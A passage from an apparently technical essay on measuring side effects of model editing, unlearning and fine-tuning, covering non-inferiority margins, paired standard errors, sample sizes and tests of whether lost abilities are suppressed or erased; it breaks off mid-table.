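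The score can also miss damage to text that the model should have retained. One English-language version of TAIDE-Gemma got a perfect 1.000 on one narrative, and its accuracy changed by 1.3 points on one multiple-choice benchmark and stayed the same on another. But its perplexity on the reference answers it was supposed to keep was 220, and the reported change implies that it was about 1.9 before training. A version of Gemma-12B scored 0.982 on the same narrative with a perplexity of 1.7.

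A multiple-choice test compares a few options with one another, so a model can still choose the right one after the sentences it used to write have become very improbable. High perplexity on its old answers shows that the edit affected much more than the narrative, but does not prove that the new answers are bad.

### Edits of equal size

A sham intervention separates the effect of an edit's direction from the effect of its size. When Wang and colleagues made a random change as large as the drawer vector, the drawer skill fell from 100% to 75%. Subtracting the real vector reduced it to zero, so the direction clearly mattered. But the random change also reduced the fragile top-drawer skill from 95% to 40%, so size alone may account for much of the damage the other edits did to that skill.

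Adding the task vector instead of subtracting it makes an even closer comparison, because it changes the same weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Addition left the drawer skill at 50%, compared with zero after subtraction. The only control in this comparison was putting the bowl on the stove, which stayed at 90% after addition and 100% after subtraction. In the four-skill matrix, the same subtraction left two other skills at 15% and zero, so a single control that resists damage can make an edit look perfectly selective when it is not.

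It would be convenient to predict collateral damage from the vectors, without running the robot. The obvious candidate is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. One might expect skills with perpendicular vectors not to disturb each other. Among the ten skills, the average cosine was 0.011 and no pair exceeded 0.018, so all the vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet subtracting them destroyed some controls and spared others. Across four sets of tasks, the average cosine stayed between 0.0132 and 0.0142, while average control success ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. (The highest figure is inflated by edits that failed to remove their own skill.)

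This failure makes sense because the angle between two vectors does not measure how sensitive one skill is to a push along the other's vector. The 5.8% came from tasks that all involve picking up an object and placing it in a basket, so Wang and colleagues hypothesize that shared movements spread the damage.

### Twenty-four removals and one average

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) removed 24 abilities, one at a time, from a version of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. They used rank-2 LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to two independent directions. The training reduced the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on questions about the target ability and penalised any effect on ordinary text.

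Accuracy on the removed ability fell from 67.5% to 41.6% on average, while average accuracy on a general set of tasks fell only from 49.7% to 47.2%. Among individual abilities, mathematics fell from 100% to 0%, moral reasoning from 94.4% to 19.4%, and analogical reasoning only from 79.5% to 75.0%. Only spatial reasoning rose, from 72.5% to 75.0%. Each test contained only a few dozen questions, and 2.5 points is one question out of 40, so this removal failed but probably didn't improve spatial reasoning.

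The model that scored zero on mathematics may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but have learned to favour the wrong ones. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than a particular wrong answer, so a model that couldn't tell the two apart would be right about half the time. A score of zero means that the model ranked the wrong answer at least as high on every question. Their loss formula, as printed, would reward favouring the wrong answer, since it keeps falling after the two probabilities become equal.

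The perplexity of ordinary text rose from 11.12 to an average of 13.90 across the removals. Removing language generation raised it to 50.60, and excluding that removal reduces the average increase from 2.8 to about 1.2. Removing memory raised perplexity to 18.01, removing reading comprehension raised it to 17.18, and removing mathematics left it unchanged. Fu and colleagues suggest that language generation depends on circuitry that many abilities share. That is plausible, but an edit that was too strong for this task would give the same result, and only a dose-response curve could distinguish the two explanations.

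Fu and colleagues report the side effects only as an average, which is the largest gap in the evidence. An average fall of 2.5 points over 24 tasks could mean a loss of 2.5 points on each, or 60 points on one and none on the rest. The average also appears to include the removed ability itself, so part of the fall is intended. Fu and colleagues tested every edited model on samples from all 24 tasks, so they have the data for a full matrix of scores by model and task.

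### When removal spreads to neighbouring text

Even a full matrix can miss damage if all the controls are far from the suppressed ability. This is a particular problem when a model is asked to forget a text. Somebody has to turn the request into a forget set, the examples that training pushes the model away from. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reciting 50 songs or books. Song lyrics appear in many places besides lyrics pages, and the researchers found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper report and a restaurant review.

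To measure recitation, Jha and colleagues divide each work into pairs of consecutive passages, each 100 characters long. The second passage counts as extractable if the model, given the first, would produce it with a probability of at least 0.001. They built forget sets by searching large training corpora for text that matched the requested works, then applied an unlearning algorithm called SimNPO. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

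| Source of the forget set | Requested text lost | Other text lost | Average change on general benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 28.9% | 51.2% | +0.3 points |
| Keyword search, later training corpus | 16.7% | 54.0% | −0.7 points |
| Exact-match search, later training corpus | 19.4% | 55.7% | −0.2 points |
| The test passages themselves | 100.0% | 100.0% | −10.4 points |

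The second column of figures covers extractable passages from works that nobody had asked to have removed. In all three searches, the model lost a larger share of these passages than of the text requested for removal. Scores on the general benchmarks barely changed, and accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by about a point at most, so the damage was mostly confined to recitation. A developer who tested only mathematics, reading and common sense would have missed it. The training seems to have weakened recitation of memorised text in general more than recitation of the 50 works.

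The last row shows that a more accurate forget set does not solve the problem, at least with this algorithm. With the exact test passages as the forget set, Llama stopped reciting any of the text, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 37.6 points. With the same passages, a different algorithm, UNDIAL, also removed all the requested text and lowered the average on general benchmarks by only 0.8 points, but it still removed 89.6% of the other text. Whether a loss is narrow or broad therefore depends on both the examples and the algorithm.

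### A side effect with a pattern

Collateral damage can be selective even when nobody is trying to remove anything. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They fine-tuned detectors on small sets of 247 images, then measured how well the models still found objects outside the new list of classes. They used coverage, the share of objects that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes overlaps sufficiently, whatever name the detector gives the box.

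Of the 752 categories absent from the fine-tuning classes, the detector had learned to find 61 during its original training. Coverage of those 61 fell by between 2.75 and 9.31 points, depending on the type of detector, while coverage of the 691 it had never learned rose by between 2.51 and 4.51 points. The pattern held for three types of detector, with five training runs each.

The untaught categories are a useful control. If fine-tuning had made the detectors worse at drawing boxes in general, coverage should have fallen for both groups. Bui and colleagues conclude that narrow fine-tuning damages only abilities the model already had.

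A simpler process could produce the same pattern. Suppose fine-tuning disturbs all boxes in the same way, so that the detector loses 10% of the objects it used to cover and gains 20% of those it used to miss. A category that starts with 90% coverage then loses 9 points and gains 2, a net loss of 7. One that starts at 50% loses 5 and gains 10, a net gain of 5. What the detector had learned affects these changes only by raising the starting level. Bui and colleagues tested a description with two such rates, and it predicted the correct direction of change for both groups in every training run. The description is incomplete, because it did not explain differences between large and small objects. Still, the opposite movements alone do not show that fine-tuning targeted learned categories.

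One of their detectors, OWLv2, can still name objects outside its new list, which allows a second comparison. After fine-tuning, a standard score that requires both a good box and the right name fell from 55.64 to 7.17 on those objects, while coverage fell only from 97.96 to 78.00. The score could have fallen further because the detector names and locates objects with separate parts and fine-tuning mainly damaged the naming part, or because naming is harder and the same general damage affects it sooner.

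### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced this problem with brain injuries. If a patient loses ability A and keeps ability B, A may be the more fragile of the two. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one injury harms A and spares B, and another does the reverse. In a classic example, the amnesic patient Henry Molaison could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. Differences in fragility alone cannot easily explain both patients. Many researchers took such pairs as evidence that the brain has separate modules for the two abilities.

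David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) showed that this inference can fail. It studied a neural network that converted written words to meanings and then to pronunciations. No part of the network was reserved for concrete words such as "bed" or for abstract words such as "hope". Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a set of "clean-up" connections, which pulled an imprecise meaning towards the nearest familiar one, had the opposite effect.

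This was because concrete words had more features in their meanings, so the network came to rely more on clean-up for them. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Plaut also found that random damage of the same size and location could have quite different effects, so a pair of striking individual cases can be misleading.

The two sets of connections were separate components, but neither was dedicated to concrete or abstract words. A researcher who saw only the pattern of losses would have wrongly inferred a separate module for each kind of word.

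In a target-and-control matrix, a double dissociation is a pair of edits that each remove one ability and spare the other. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenVLA-7B, a larger robot policy. Subtracting the drawer vector reduced the drawer skill from 70% to zero and left the bowl-on-stove skill at 100%. Subtracting the bowl vector reduced the bowl skill from 90% to zero and the drawer skill only from 70% to 60%, a drop that could easily be due to chance with only 10 or 20 attempts per cell. The smaller policy showed no double dissociation between the same two skills because the bowl skill was hard to remove.

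The OpenVLA-7B result makes it unlikely that one of the two skills is simply more fragile. Some changes to the weights harm one skill and not the other, so the skills depend on the weights in different ways. This does not show that each skill has its own weights, because two skills can use all the same weights and still be sensitive to different changes in them.

A claim of reallocated capacity holds only if the removed ability occupied capacity that its removal released. Losing only the targeted ability does not establish this, and heavy collateral damage does not show that two abilities shared a limited resource. For example, several methods of removing the drawer skill damaged the other nine skills, yet the policy trained without the drawer skill performed those nine normally.

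## Showing that protected abilities were not harmed

A test that finds no significant fall in a protected ability may have been too small to detect one. Wang and colleagues gave their simulated robot 20 attempts at each skill. If an edit had cut one skill from 20 successes to 16, a standard test would have given a p-value of about 0.11, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so the loss of a fifth of the successes would not have counted as significant.

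Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, relied on this kind of result. They added a term to SimNPO, the unlearning algorithm that Jha and colleagues used, to push the model's internal representations of what it should forget away from those of what it should keep. They then compared models unlearned with and without the term. Neither is the base model, but the statistics work the same way. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model without the term solved 74 and the model with it solved 68. This drop of 3.7 percentage points was only 0.67 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. No score in their general tests moved by more than 1.2 standard errors, and they read the results as showing that capability was preserved.

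Their figures imply these 95% intervals, which treat the two models' answers as independent:

| Test | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +1.0 | −2.7 to +4.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.6 | −6.8 to +5.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −3.7 | −14.4 to +7.1 |

The MMLU result is good evidence of preservation because it rules out a loss of even one point. The HumanEval result is compatible with a loss of 14 points, so it is weak evidence either way. Tang and Khanna applied the same standard to gains and claimed no improvement from the scores that rose. But the standard makes it easier to pass with a small test, because a loss is less likely to be statistically significant when there are fewer problems.

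### Reversing the burden of proof

Medical researchers have a test for this situation, called a non-inferiority trial. When an effective drug already exists for a deadly disease, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the old one and try to show that it is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains the logic. Researchers first set a margin, the largest loss they will accept. They then assume that the new drug is worse by at least that much and test whether the data rule this out.

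For a protected ability, with *m* as the margin, the two hypotheses are:

harmed: base score − tuned score ≥ *m*

non-inferior: base score − tuned score < *m*

The tuned model passes if the 95% interval for the score difference (tuned minus base) lies entirely above −*m*. A model whose true loss is exactly *m* points will pass about 2.5% of the time. With a 3-point margin, the MMLU and GSM8K results above pass, while MBPP and HumanEval fail.

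Failing to show that an ability stayed within a set margin does not show that it was harmed. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a method for making AI agents follow rules, set a margin of 0.10 on the reward the agents earned. Four of its six comparisons failed because 15 tasks gave intervals wider than the margin. In two runs of one configuration, the reward changed by −0.133 and +0.133. The paper sensibly concludes that 15 tasks are too few.

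An equivalence test is stricter. It requires the whole interval to lie between −*m* and +*m*, so a large improvement fails as well. These invented intervals show how the verdicts differ with a 3-point margin:

| 95% interval, tuned minus base | Significant difference | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1 to +5 | No | Yes | No |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes, worse | Yes | Yes |
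| −5 to +1 | No | No | No |
| −8 to −4 | Yes, worse | No | No |

A developer who only wants to protect reading comprehension has no reason to reject a model that improves on it, so a non-inferiority test is usually the right choice. An equivalence test suits claims that two models are interchangeable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses one for models that developers have shrunk to save memory and describe as nearly unchanged. Its preregistration, a plan fixed before the results are known, rules out treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence. Many equivalence tests use a 90% confidence interval, which allows a 5% chance of error at each end. The European drug regulator, the EMA, asks for 95% in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

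### How large a loss is acceptable

Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared 15 pairs of test conditions. Three pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and all 15 were with a margin of 10. One pair differed by 2.1 points with an interval of −2.0 to +6.2, which falls within the 10-point margin but not the 5-point one.

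In drug trials, researchers set the margin in two steps. They first make a cautious estimate, from earlier trials, of the old drug's whole benefit over a placebo, because a margin larger than that would let a useless drug pass. They then make a medical judgement about how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. The FDA's example is reteplase, a heart attack treatment. Earlier trials suggested that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 at the lower end of the confidence interval. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of the 2.1 points, which made the margin 1.05 points. Reteplase met this margin and the FDA approved it.

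On a multiple-choice test, the score expected from guessing is the equivalent of the placebo result in a drug trial. If the base model scores 30% on 1,000 questions with four options, its true score could be as low as 27.2%, only 2.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost the ability completely might therefore still be within 3 points of the base model. If the base model scores 99%, the same margin allows the error rate to quadruple, from 1% to 4%. A 3-point margin therefore needs a justification based on the test and the model's intended use.

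*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers for gastrointestinal disease, sets its equivalence margin at three images in a hundred because an endoscopist will review the outputs. It also reports the smallest margin at which the classifiers would count as equivalent, so readers who disagree with that choice can apply their own margin.

The rule in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) is less convincing. Its margin is the larger of half the measured benefit of a comparison method and twice the standard error of the original model's score. The standard-error term is meant to prevent an implausibly tight margin when the benefit is small. But it also permits a bigger loss when fewer prompts are tested, and the margin could exceed the whole benefit it is meant to preserve. The EMA draft warns against choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin" just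 because the right one would need too large a trial.

The regulators differ on whether a benefit elsewhere can justify a wider margin. This matters for fine-tuning because developers can nearly always point to a gain on the target task. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug proves to have an important advantage, such as better safety. Under the EMA draft, an assumed advantage cannot justify a wider margin at the planning stage. Researchers should preferably demonstrate the advantage separately and then weigh it against the loss. That seems the better rule for models too. A developer can decide that gaining 20 points in mathematics is worth losing 4 in reading, but should report the drop in reading as a loss rather than widen the margin until reading counts as preserved.

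Staying within a margin is weak evidence of no harm if the margin was chosen after the results were known, because nobody can tell whether the results influenced the choice. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen the outcomes. All five comparisons fell within it, and the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

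### How many questions a test needs

The intervals for Tang and Khanna's results are wider than they need to be, because both models answered the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. With *F* as the share of questions that go from right to wrong and *BT* as the share that go from wrong to right, both before any correction for guessing, the paired standard error for *n* questions is

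SE = √[(*F* + *BT* − (*BT* − *F*)²) / *n*]

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used an equivalent formula to compare models on the same 100 questions before and after fine-tuning. The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, both models scored 70%, but 120 answers changed from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. The paired standard error is √(0.24/1,000), or 1.55 points, so the 95% interval is 3.04 points either way. The fine-tuned model therefore narrowly fails a 3-point margin despite the equal scores. If only 50 answers had changed in each direction, the interval would be 1.96 points either way, and the model would pass.

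Even a paired analysis would not show that HumanEval performance was unharmed. Tang and Khanna don't report how many answers changed, but a net loss of six means that at least six did. If exactly six had changed, all for the worse, the interval would still extend to a loss of about 6.5 points.

The same reasoning gives the number of questions to use. If the models disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the ability is truly unchanged, then

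*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*² = 7.84 × *d* / *m*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 2.5% chance of passing a model that has lost exactly *m*, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance that an unharmed model passes.

| Questions on which the models disagree | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 157 | 436 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 314 | 871 | 7,840 |
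| 24% | 753 | 2,091 | 18,816 |

Cutting the margin to a third requires nine times as many questions. With 10% disagreement, HumanEval's 164 problems could support a margin of only about 7 points. If the developer expects a true loss of one point, a 3-point margin requires about 1,960 questions instead of 871, because the expected loss is only two points below the margin.

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Running the same questions again averages out the randomness in the answers but does not add independent questions. *Stateful CARS* had 90 paired runs on 15 tasks, and its analysis correctly treats them as 15 units rather than 90.

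### Significantly worse and still within the margin

With enough questions, the two kinds of test can appear to contradict each other. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, modified the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct so that the middle 12 of its 24 layers can run several times before it answers, with the aim of letting it work through a chain of steps internally. The training changed about 180 million of the model's 496 million parameters, so it could plausibly have damaged other abilities.

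Shapiro set a 3-point margin in advance and tested four saved versions on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, with the middle layers running only once. He reports that all eight comparisons passed. The one notable fall was on ARC-Easy, where the base model answered 3,976 of 5,197 questions correctly and one trained version answered 3,962. The p-value for this fall was 0.0385, which is significant on its own, but it rose to 0.308 after Shapiro corrected for making eight comparisons.

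Neither p-value tests whether the loss stayed within the margin, since both test for any difference. The paper gives no confidence limits and does not state whether the limit or only the observed difference had to be within 3 points. The model clearly passed on ARC-Easy under either rule. The observed fall is 0.27 points. The p-value is consistent with 27 answers changing from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, which gives a paired interval of −0.51 to −0.03 points. Even the wider unpaired interval reaches a loss of only 1.9 points. The model was probably very slightly worse on this test. The paper gives no counts for the other seven verdicts, so readers cannot check them in this way.

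The correction deserves some suspicion when a developer wants to show that nothing was harmed, because it is meant to prevent false alarms and the developer benefits from fewer alarms. Reporting the small loss along with the passing result would be more informative than arguing about whether the loss was significant.

A test too small to show that an ability was unharmed can still be useful as a warning. Shapiro also ran a check of 64 arithmetic questions during training, with a 3-point boundary. One run stopped when its score fell from 60 correct answers to 58, a drop of 3.1 points, though he says two answers are not evidence of damage. This is a cautious stopping rule. Passing the check would be only weak evidence that arithmetic was unharmed, because at 10% disagreement the interval on 64 questions is nearly 8 points either way.

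### Tests that could not have shown the harm

Careless measurement usually makes a difference harder to find. That hurts researchers trying to show that a drug is better, but helps those running a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a drug is not worse by more than a set margin. Suppose a faulty parser marks 30% of both models' correct answers wrong at random. A true loss of 4 points then shows up as 2.8, and with enough questions the tuned model passes a 3-point margin that it should fail. Such a test lacks what the FDA calls assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a specified size.

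Very hard and very easy benchmarks can both fail to show damage from fine-tuning. If a model scores near zero before fine-tuning, its score can barely fall. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which describes a method for training a model through disagreement with itself, reports one benchmark on which every version scored near zero and says that this benchmark "carries no reading at all". A model can also lose its ability to solve hard problems and still get full marks on an easy benchmark.

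Drug researchers can check assay sensitivity directly by adding a placebo group, when ethics allow it. Language model researchers can easily do the equivalent by running a model with known damage through the same test to see whether it fails. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* makes a comparison of this kind. It set a margin of 5 points for how far accuracy could fall when another model, gpt-5-mini, challenged the answers. The trained model passed, with an interval of −1.5 to +6.1 points for the change in accuracy. The base model failed, with an interval of −28.8 to −13.5, which shows that the challenge was strong enough to reveal a weakness.

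Shapiro similarly argues that his results are meaningful because the same battery of tests detected real damage after other kinds of training. This is partly right, but the damage in those later runs appeared in checks on the trained task and on versions of it worded in everyday language, not in the ARC scores. An earlier version of the model provides better evidence for ARC. With the middle layers running once, it and the base model each answered 155 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but it answered only 71 correctly when those layers ran eight times. The test can evidently detect a collapse, but the passing result is narrow because it covers only a single run through those layers.

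### Several protected abilities at once

Developers usually want to protect more than one ability, and they can claim that all of them survived only if each one passes its test. The tests need no correction for multiple testing. If any ability has fallen by more than its margin, developers would wrongly claim that all survived only if that ability passed by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

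Requiring a model to pass every test makes an unharmed model more likely to fail. If five independent tests each have 80% power, an unharmed model has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of passing all five. The chance is higher if the results tend to rise and fall together. Raising it from 33% to 80% requires about 96% power per test. With a 3-point margin and 10% disagreement, that takes about 1,500 questions per ability instead of 871.

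Averaging the abilities into one score requires far fewer questions, but it hides individual losses, as mean control loss did for removal. For example, Shapiro compared full training with a LoRA version that trained only about 6 million parameters. On the task both had learned, which requires between 1 and 14 steps, the full version got 1,506 of 1,792 questions right and the LoRA version got 1,501. Only the full version was right on 145 questions, and only the LoRA version was right on 140. The interval for the difference (LoRA minus full) is therefore −2.1 to +1.6 points, within a 3-point margin.

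Shapiro had also required the reduced version to stay within 8 correct answers of the full one at every number of steps, with 128 questions for each. At 12, 13 and 14 steps it got 12, 14 and 13 fewer answers right than the full version, a gap of roughly 10 percentage points, so it failed. The total did not show this because the reduced version scored better on shorter problems.

Losses can also accumulate over successive rounds of fine-tuning. If each new version is allowed to lose up to 3 points compared with the last, the score could fall by nearly 15 points over five rounds without any version failing. Comparing every version with the original base model, as Shapiro did with his four versions, would reveal the total loss.

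### One model or a training method

The intervals so far apply only to the particular models tested. A developer who wants to release one tuned model only needs to test that model on many questions. A claim that a training method preserves an ability is broader, because another run of the same method may give a different result.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos made three runs with different seeds. With only three runs, the standard error has to be multiplied by 4.3 instead of 1.96 to get a 95% interval. For their method's average score, that interval is nearly 11 points either way. Adding more questions would not bring it within a 3-point margin, however many were added. If the spread between these runs is typical, that would take nearly 20 runs.

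*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tests whether training a model on human preferences lowers its other abilities, using eight seeds and an equivalence margin of 5 points. To account for both kinds of uncertainty, it calculates one interval from the differences between runs and another from the differences between questions. Its main claim requires every task to pass. Pilot runs with two of the eight seeds informed the plan, which the researchers froze before running the other six, so those six are the cleaner test.

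A model's answers often flip between right and wrong even when nobody has altered the model, according to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which offers a paired test for detecting damage. The paper cites work in which reasoning models' accuracy shifted by up to 9% after changes that should have had no effect.

### Abilities that nobody tested

A non-inferiority result covers only the listed abilities, as the developer measured them. Most of Jha and colleagues' attempts to remove songs and books would have stayed within a non-inferiority margin on general benchmarks, despite the damage to other memorised text.

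Tang and Khanna found this kind of loss because they tested for it. With the new term at full strength, the model's replies to questions about the forgotten material became repetitive. The share taken up by the most frequent four-word sequence rose from 5.6% to 47.4%, and a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a reply was clean text fell from 0.868 to 0.585. None of their general tests covers these replies. A weaker setting kept the replies coherent and still improved the unlearning score, but a developer relying only on the general tests would not have known there was a choice to make between the two settings.

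## Testing whether a lost ability is gone or only unexpressed

If a model's trivia score really has fallen from 70% to 30%, the weights may no longer contain the facts, or the model may still have them but no longer produce them. Restoration tests check whether the ability can be brought back without restoring the original weights, since restoring those would bring it back in either case. A more forceful attempt uncovers more hidden ability, but is also more likely to teach the model the ability again.

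| Attempt | If the ability returns | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | It was still in the weights, unless the new prompt gives away answers | Another prompt might work |
| Supply the opening words of an answer | It was still in the weights, unless those words would also help a model without the ability | The model may go wrong later in the answer |
| Retrain briefly on related material | Something remained, if a model that never had the ability learns more slowly | The retraining may have been too short or used poor settings |
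| Retrain on some facts and test others | The tested facts were still in the weights, if nobody could infer them from the others | Erasure is more likely, but not certain |

### Prompts and opening words

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so a new prompt that restores a lost ability is strong evidence that the ability was only suppressed. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording questions or adding five solved examples could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold.

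In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) call a loss "pseudo forgetting" when the model still has the ability but the usual instruction no longer triggers it. They trained models on a series of tasks and then retested them on the earlier ones. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task.

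Sun and colleagues first gave the models the opening of a correct explanation. Llama2-13B returned to its earlier accuracy on two tasks with 30% and 40% of the explanation. Smaller models needed more, up to 80% for Qwen2-0.5B. But the researchers' own check found that openings longer than 20% gave away information about the answer, and a model that receives most of an explanation may only have to state the conclusion. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models recovered part of their performance with 20%, which is better evidence that the ability was still there.

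Their second method added a meaningless string of text to the instruction. This restored correct answers to over 90% of a sample of questions that the models had answered correctly before the later training but wrongly after it. Sun and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as direct evidence that the models had forgotten nothing, because a computer search found a separate string for each question, guided by the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a search like this might also succeed on a model that never learned the task. Running the search with wrong answers as the goal would show how often it can force a chosen answer. A single string that worked on all the questions would be much better evidence, since it could not encode the answer to each one.

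### A model that reasons in another model's style

Testing with opening words is more informative when a second model is given the same words. In 2026 experiments, researchers fine-tuned several models on general chat answers written by a different model, a method they call off-model training. The tuned models mostly kept their scores for following instructions and multiple-choice knowledge, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially hard problems that need long written reasoning.

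Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from stronger models, so a weak teacher does not fully explain the decline. The researchers tentatively concluded that the training pushed models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which the models used badly. To test this, they started the solutions of Qwen models trained on a small Llama model's answers with text from the original Qwen. Performance rose much faster than when Llama models received the same openings. If training had reduced Qwen to Llama's level of mathematics, the openings should have helped both about equally.

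A little retraining on the tuned model's own earlier chat answers also usually restored most of the lost performance. Those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests, so they could hardly have taught the model to solve the problems. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on a mix of its own answers and the other model's, with a different label for each. The model then did badly at mathematics under the other model's label and normally under its own. The same weights could therefore produce both results, which is hard to reconcile with general damage.

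When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models recovered but Llama-70B remained partly impaired. Each test had only 200 questions, so a model could still be several points worse even when its recovery looks complete.

### Scores that return during unrelated training

An ability can also come back without any attempt to restore it. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) took a model that answers questions about images and trained it on five tasks in turn. After each task, they measured its average score on eight other benchmarks, including ones on charts, documents and science questions. Training on counting objects lowered this average from 0.76 to 0.63. Training on medical images, the next task, raised it to 0.74.

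The medical questions probably did not teach the model to read charts again. When Zhu and colleagues gave the original model the same medical training, its average on the eight benchmarks fell by 0.9 points. Training on bird species produced a similar recovery in another sequence, so the recovery did not depend on medical images.

They attribute the loss to a bias towards answering with numbers, which the model picked up from the counting task. After training on counting, one version described a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". To measure the bias, they had models caption 100 images and recorded how much probability each model assigned to number words and digits as it wrote. Versions with a stronger bias tended to score lower on the eight benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bias and the loss both grow as training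 on counting continues, and other effects of the training could grow with them.

A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. Each layer of the model contains a block that detects patterns and then writes a result into the signal that produces the next word. Zhu and colleagues froze the part that writes and trained only the part that detects. Averaged over three sequences of tasks, this raised scores on the task being trained by 30.5 points and lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 2.1. Training the whole language model gained 31.8 points and lost 23.3, so training only the detecting part kept nearly all of the gain and avoided most of the loss.

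The return to 0.74 was partial, and a later task could undo it. When Zhu and colleagues trained every part of the model, it finished the three sequences an average of 27.4 points below its original score on the eight benchmarks. A single measurement at the end can therefore make a temporary bias look like a permanent loss.

### Thin wrappers over a counting program

Researchers can check more directly which abilities survive fine-tuning when they chose the model's original abilities themselves. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) worked with small transformers. They made some with Tracr, which translates a written program directly into a model's weights, and trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar. In a typical experiment, they took a model that could count the letter "a" in a string and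 fine-tuned it to count "b" instead.

In some of the training data for the grammar models, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a". A model could therefore count "b" correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one. Such a model fails a test of the old ability because it no longer reports how often "a" occurs, but it still computes that number. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper".

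Several tests gave evidence of wrappers. In the grammar-trained models, deleting 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons restored the ability to count "a". A simple readout trained on the model's intermediate signals could also recover the count. In the Tracr models, which are easier to inspect, the part of the network that had detected "a" before fine-tuning usually still did so afterward.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes underlying abilities. Their experiments made this outcome likely, because they used learning rates well below those of the original training, and the wrapper depended on a shortcut in the data. With a larger learning rate and no shortcut, the Tracr model's attention pattern did change. Their results give good reason to expect suppression after gentle fine-tuning on a closely related task, but are weaker evidence about long training that changes all the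 weights for an unrelated purpose.

### The never-learned control

Jain and colleagues also retrained their models on the old task, and the ability often returned after few steps. A quick return does not establish that anything was left, because some abilities are easy to learn from nothing. The number of steps needs to be compared with the number it takes to train the same ability into a model that never had it.

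The right comparison is a matched model that never had the ability. It should have the same size, the same other abilities and the same retraining. For a chosen score, let *N*(tuned) be the number of steps (or examples) that the tuned model needs to reach it, and *N*(never) the number that the control needs. Then

savings = 1 − *N*(tuned) / *N*(never)

Savings are zero if having had the ability before doesn't speed up relearning, and close to 1 if the ability returns almost at once. In the counting experiments, the control, which could count only "b", needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count "a" with perfect accuracy. In the hardest case for revival, a model that had once counted "a" needed about 3,000 steps, so savings were only about a third. Where the original training had included more practice at counting "b", the ability to count "a" began to work again within 100 to 1,000 steps.

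Jain and colleagues made the same comparison with models that write simple English stories. They first trained models to include features such as plot twists on request, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. The control had seen no stories with twists in its original training. All the models then received training to write twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the control and for the two tuned models that started at the same level:

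| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuned to omit twists, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
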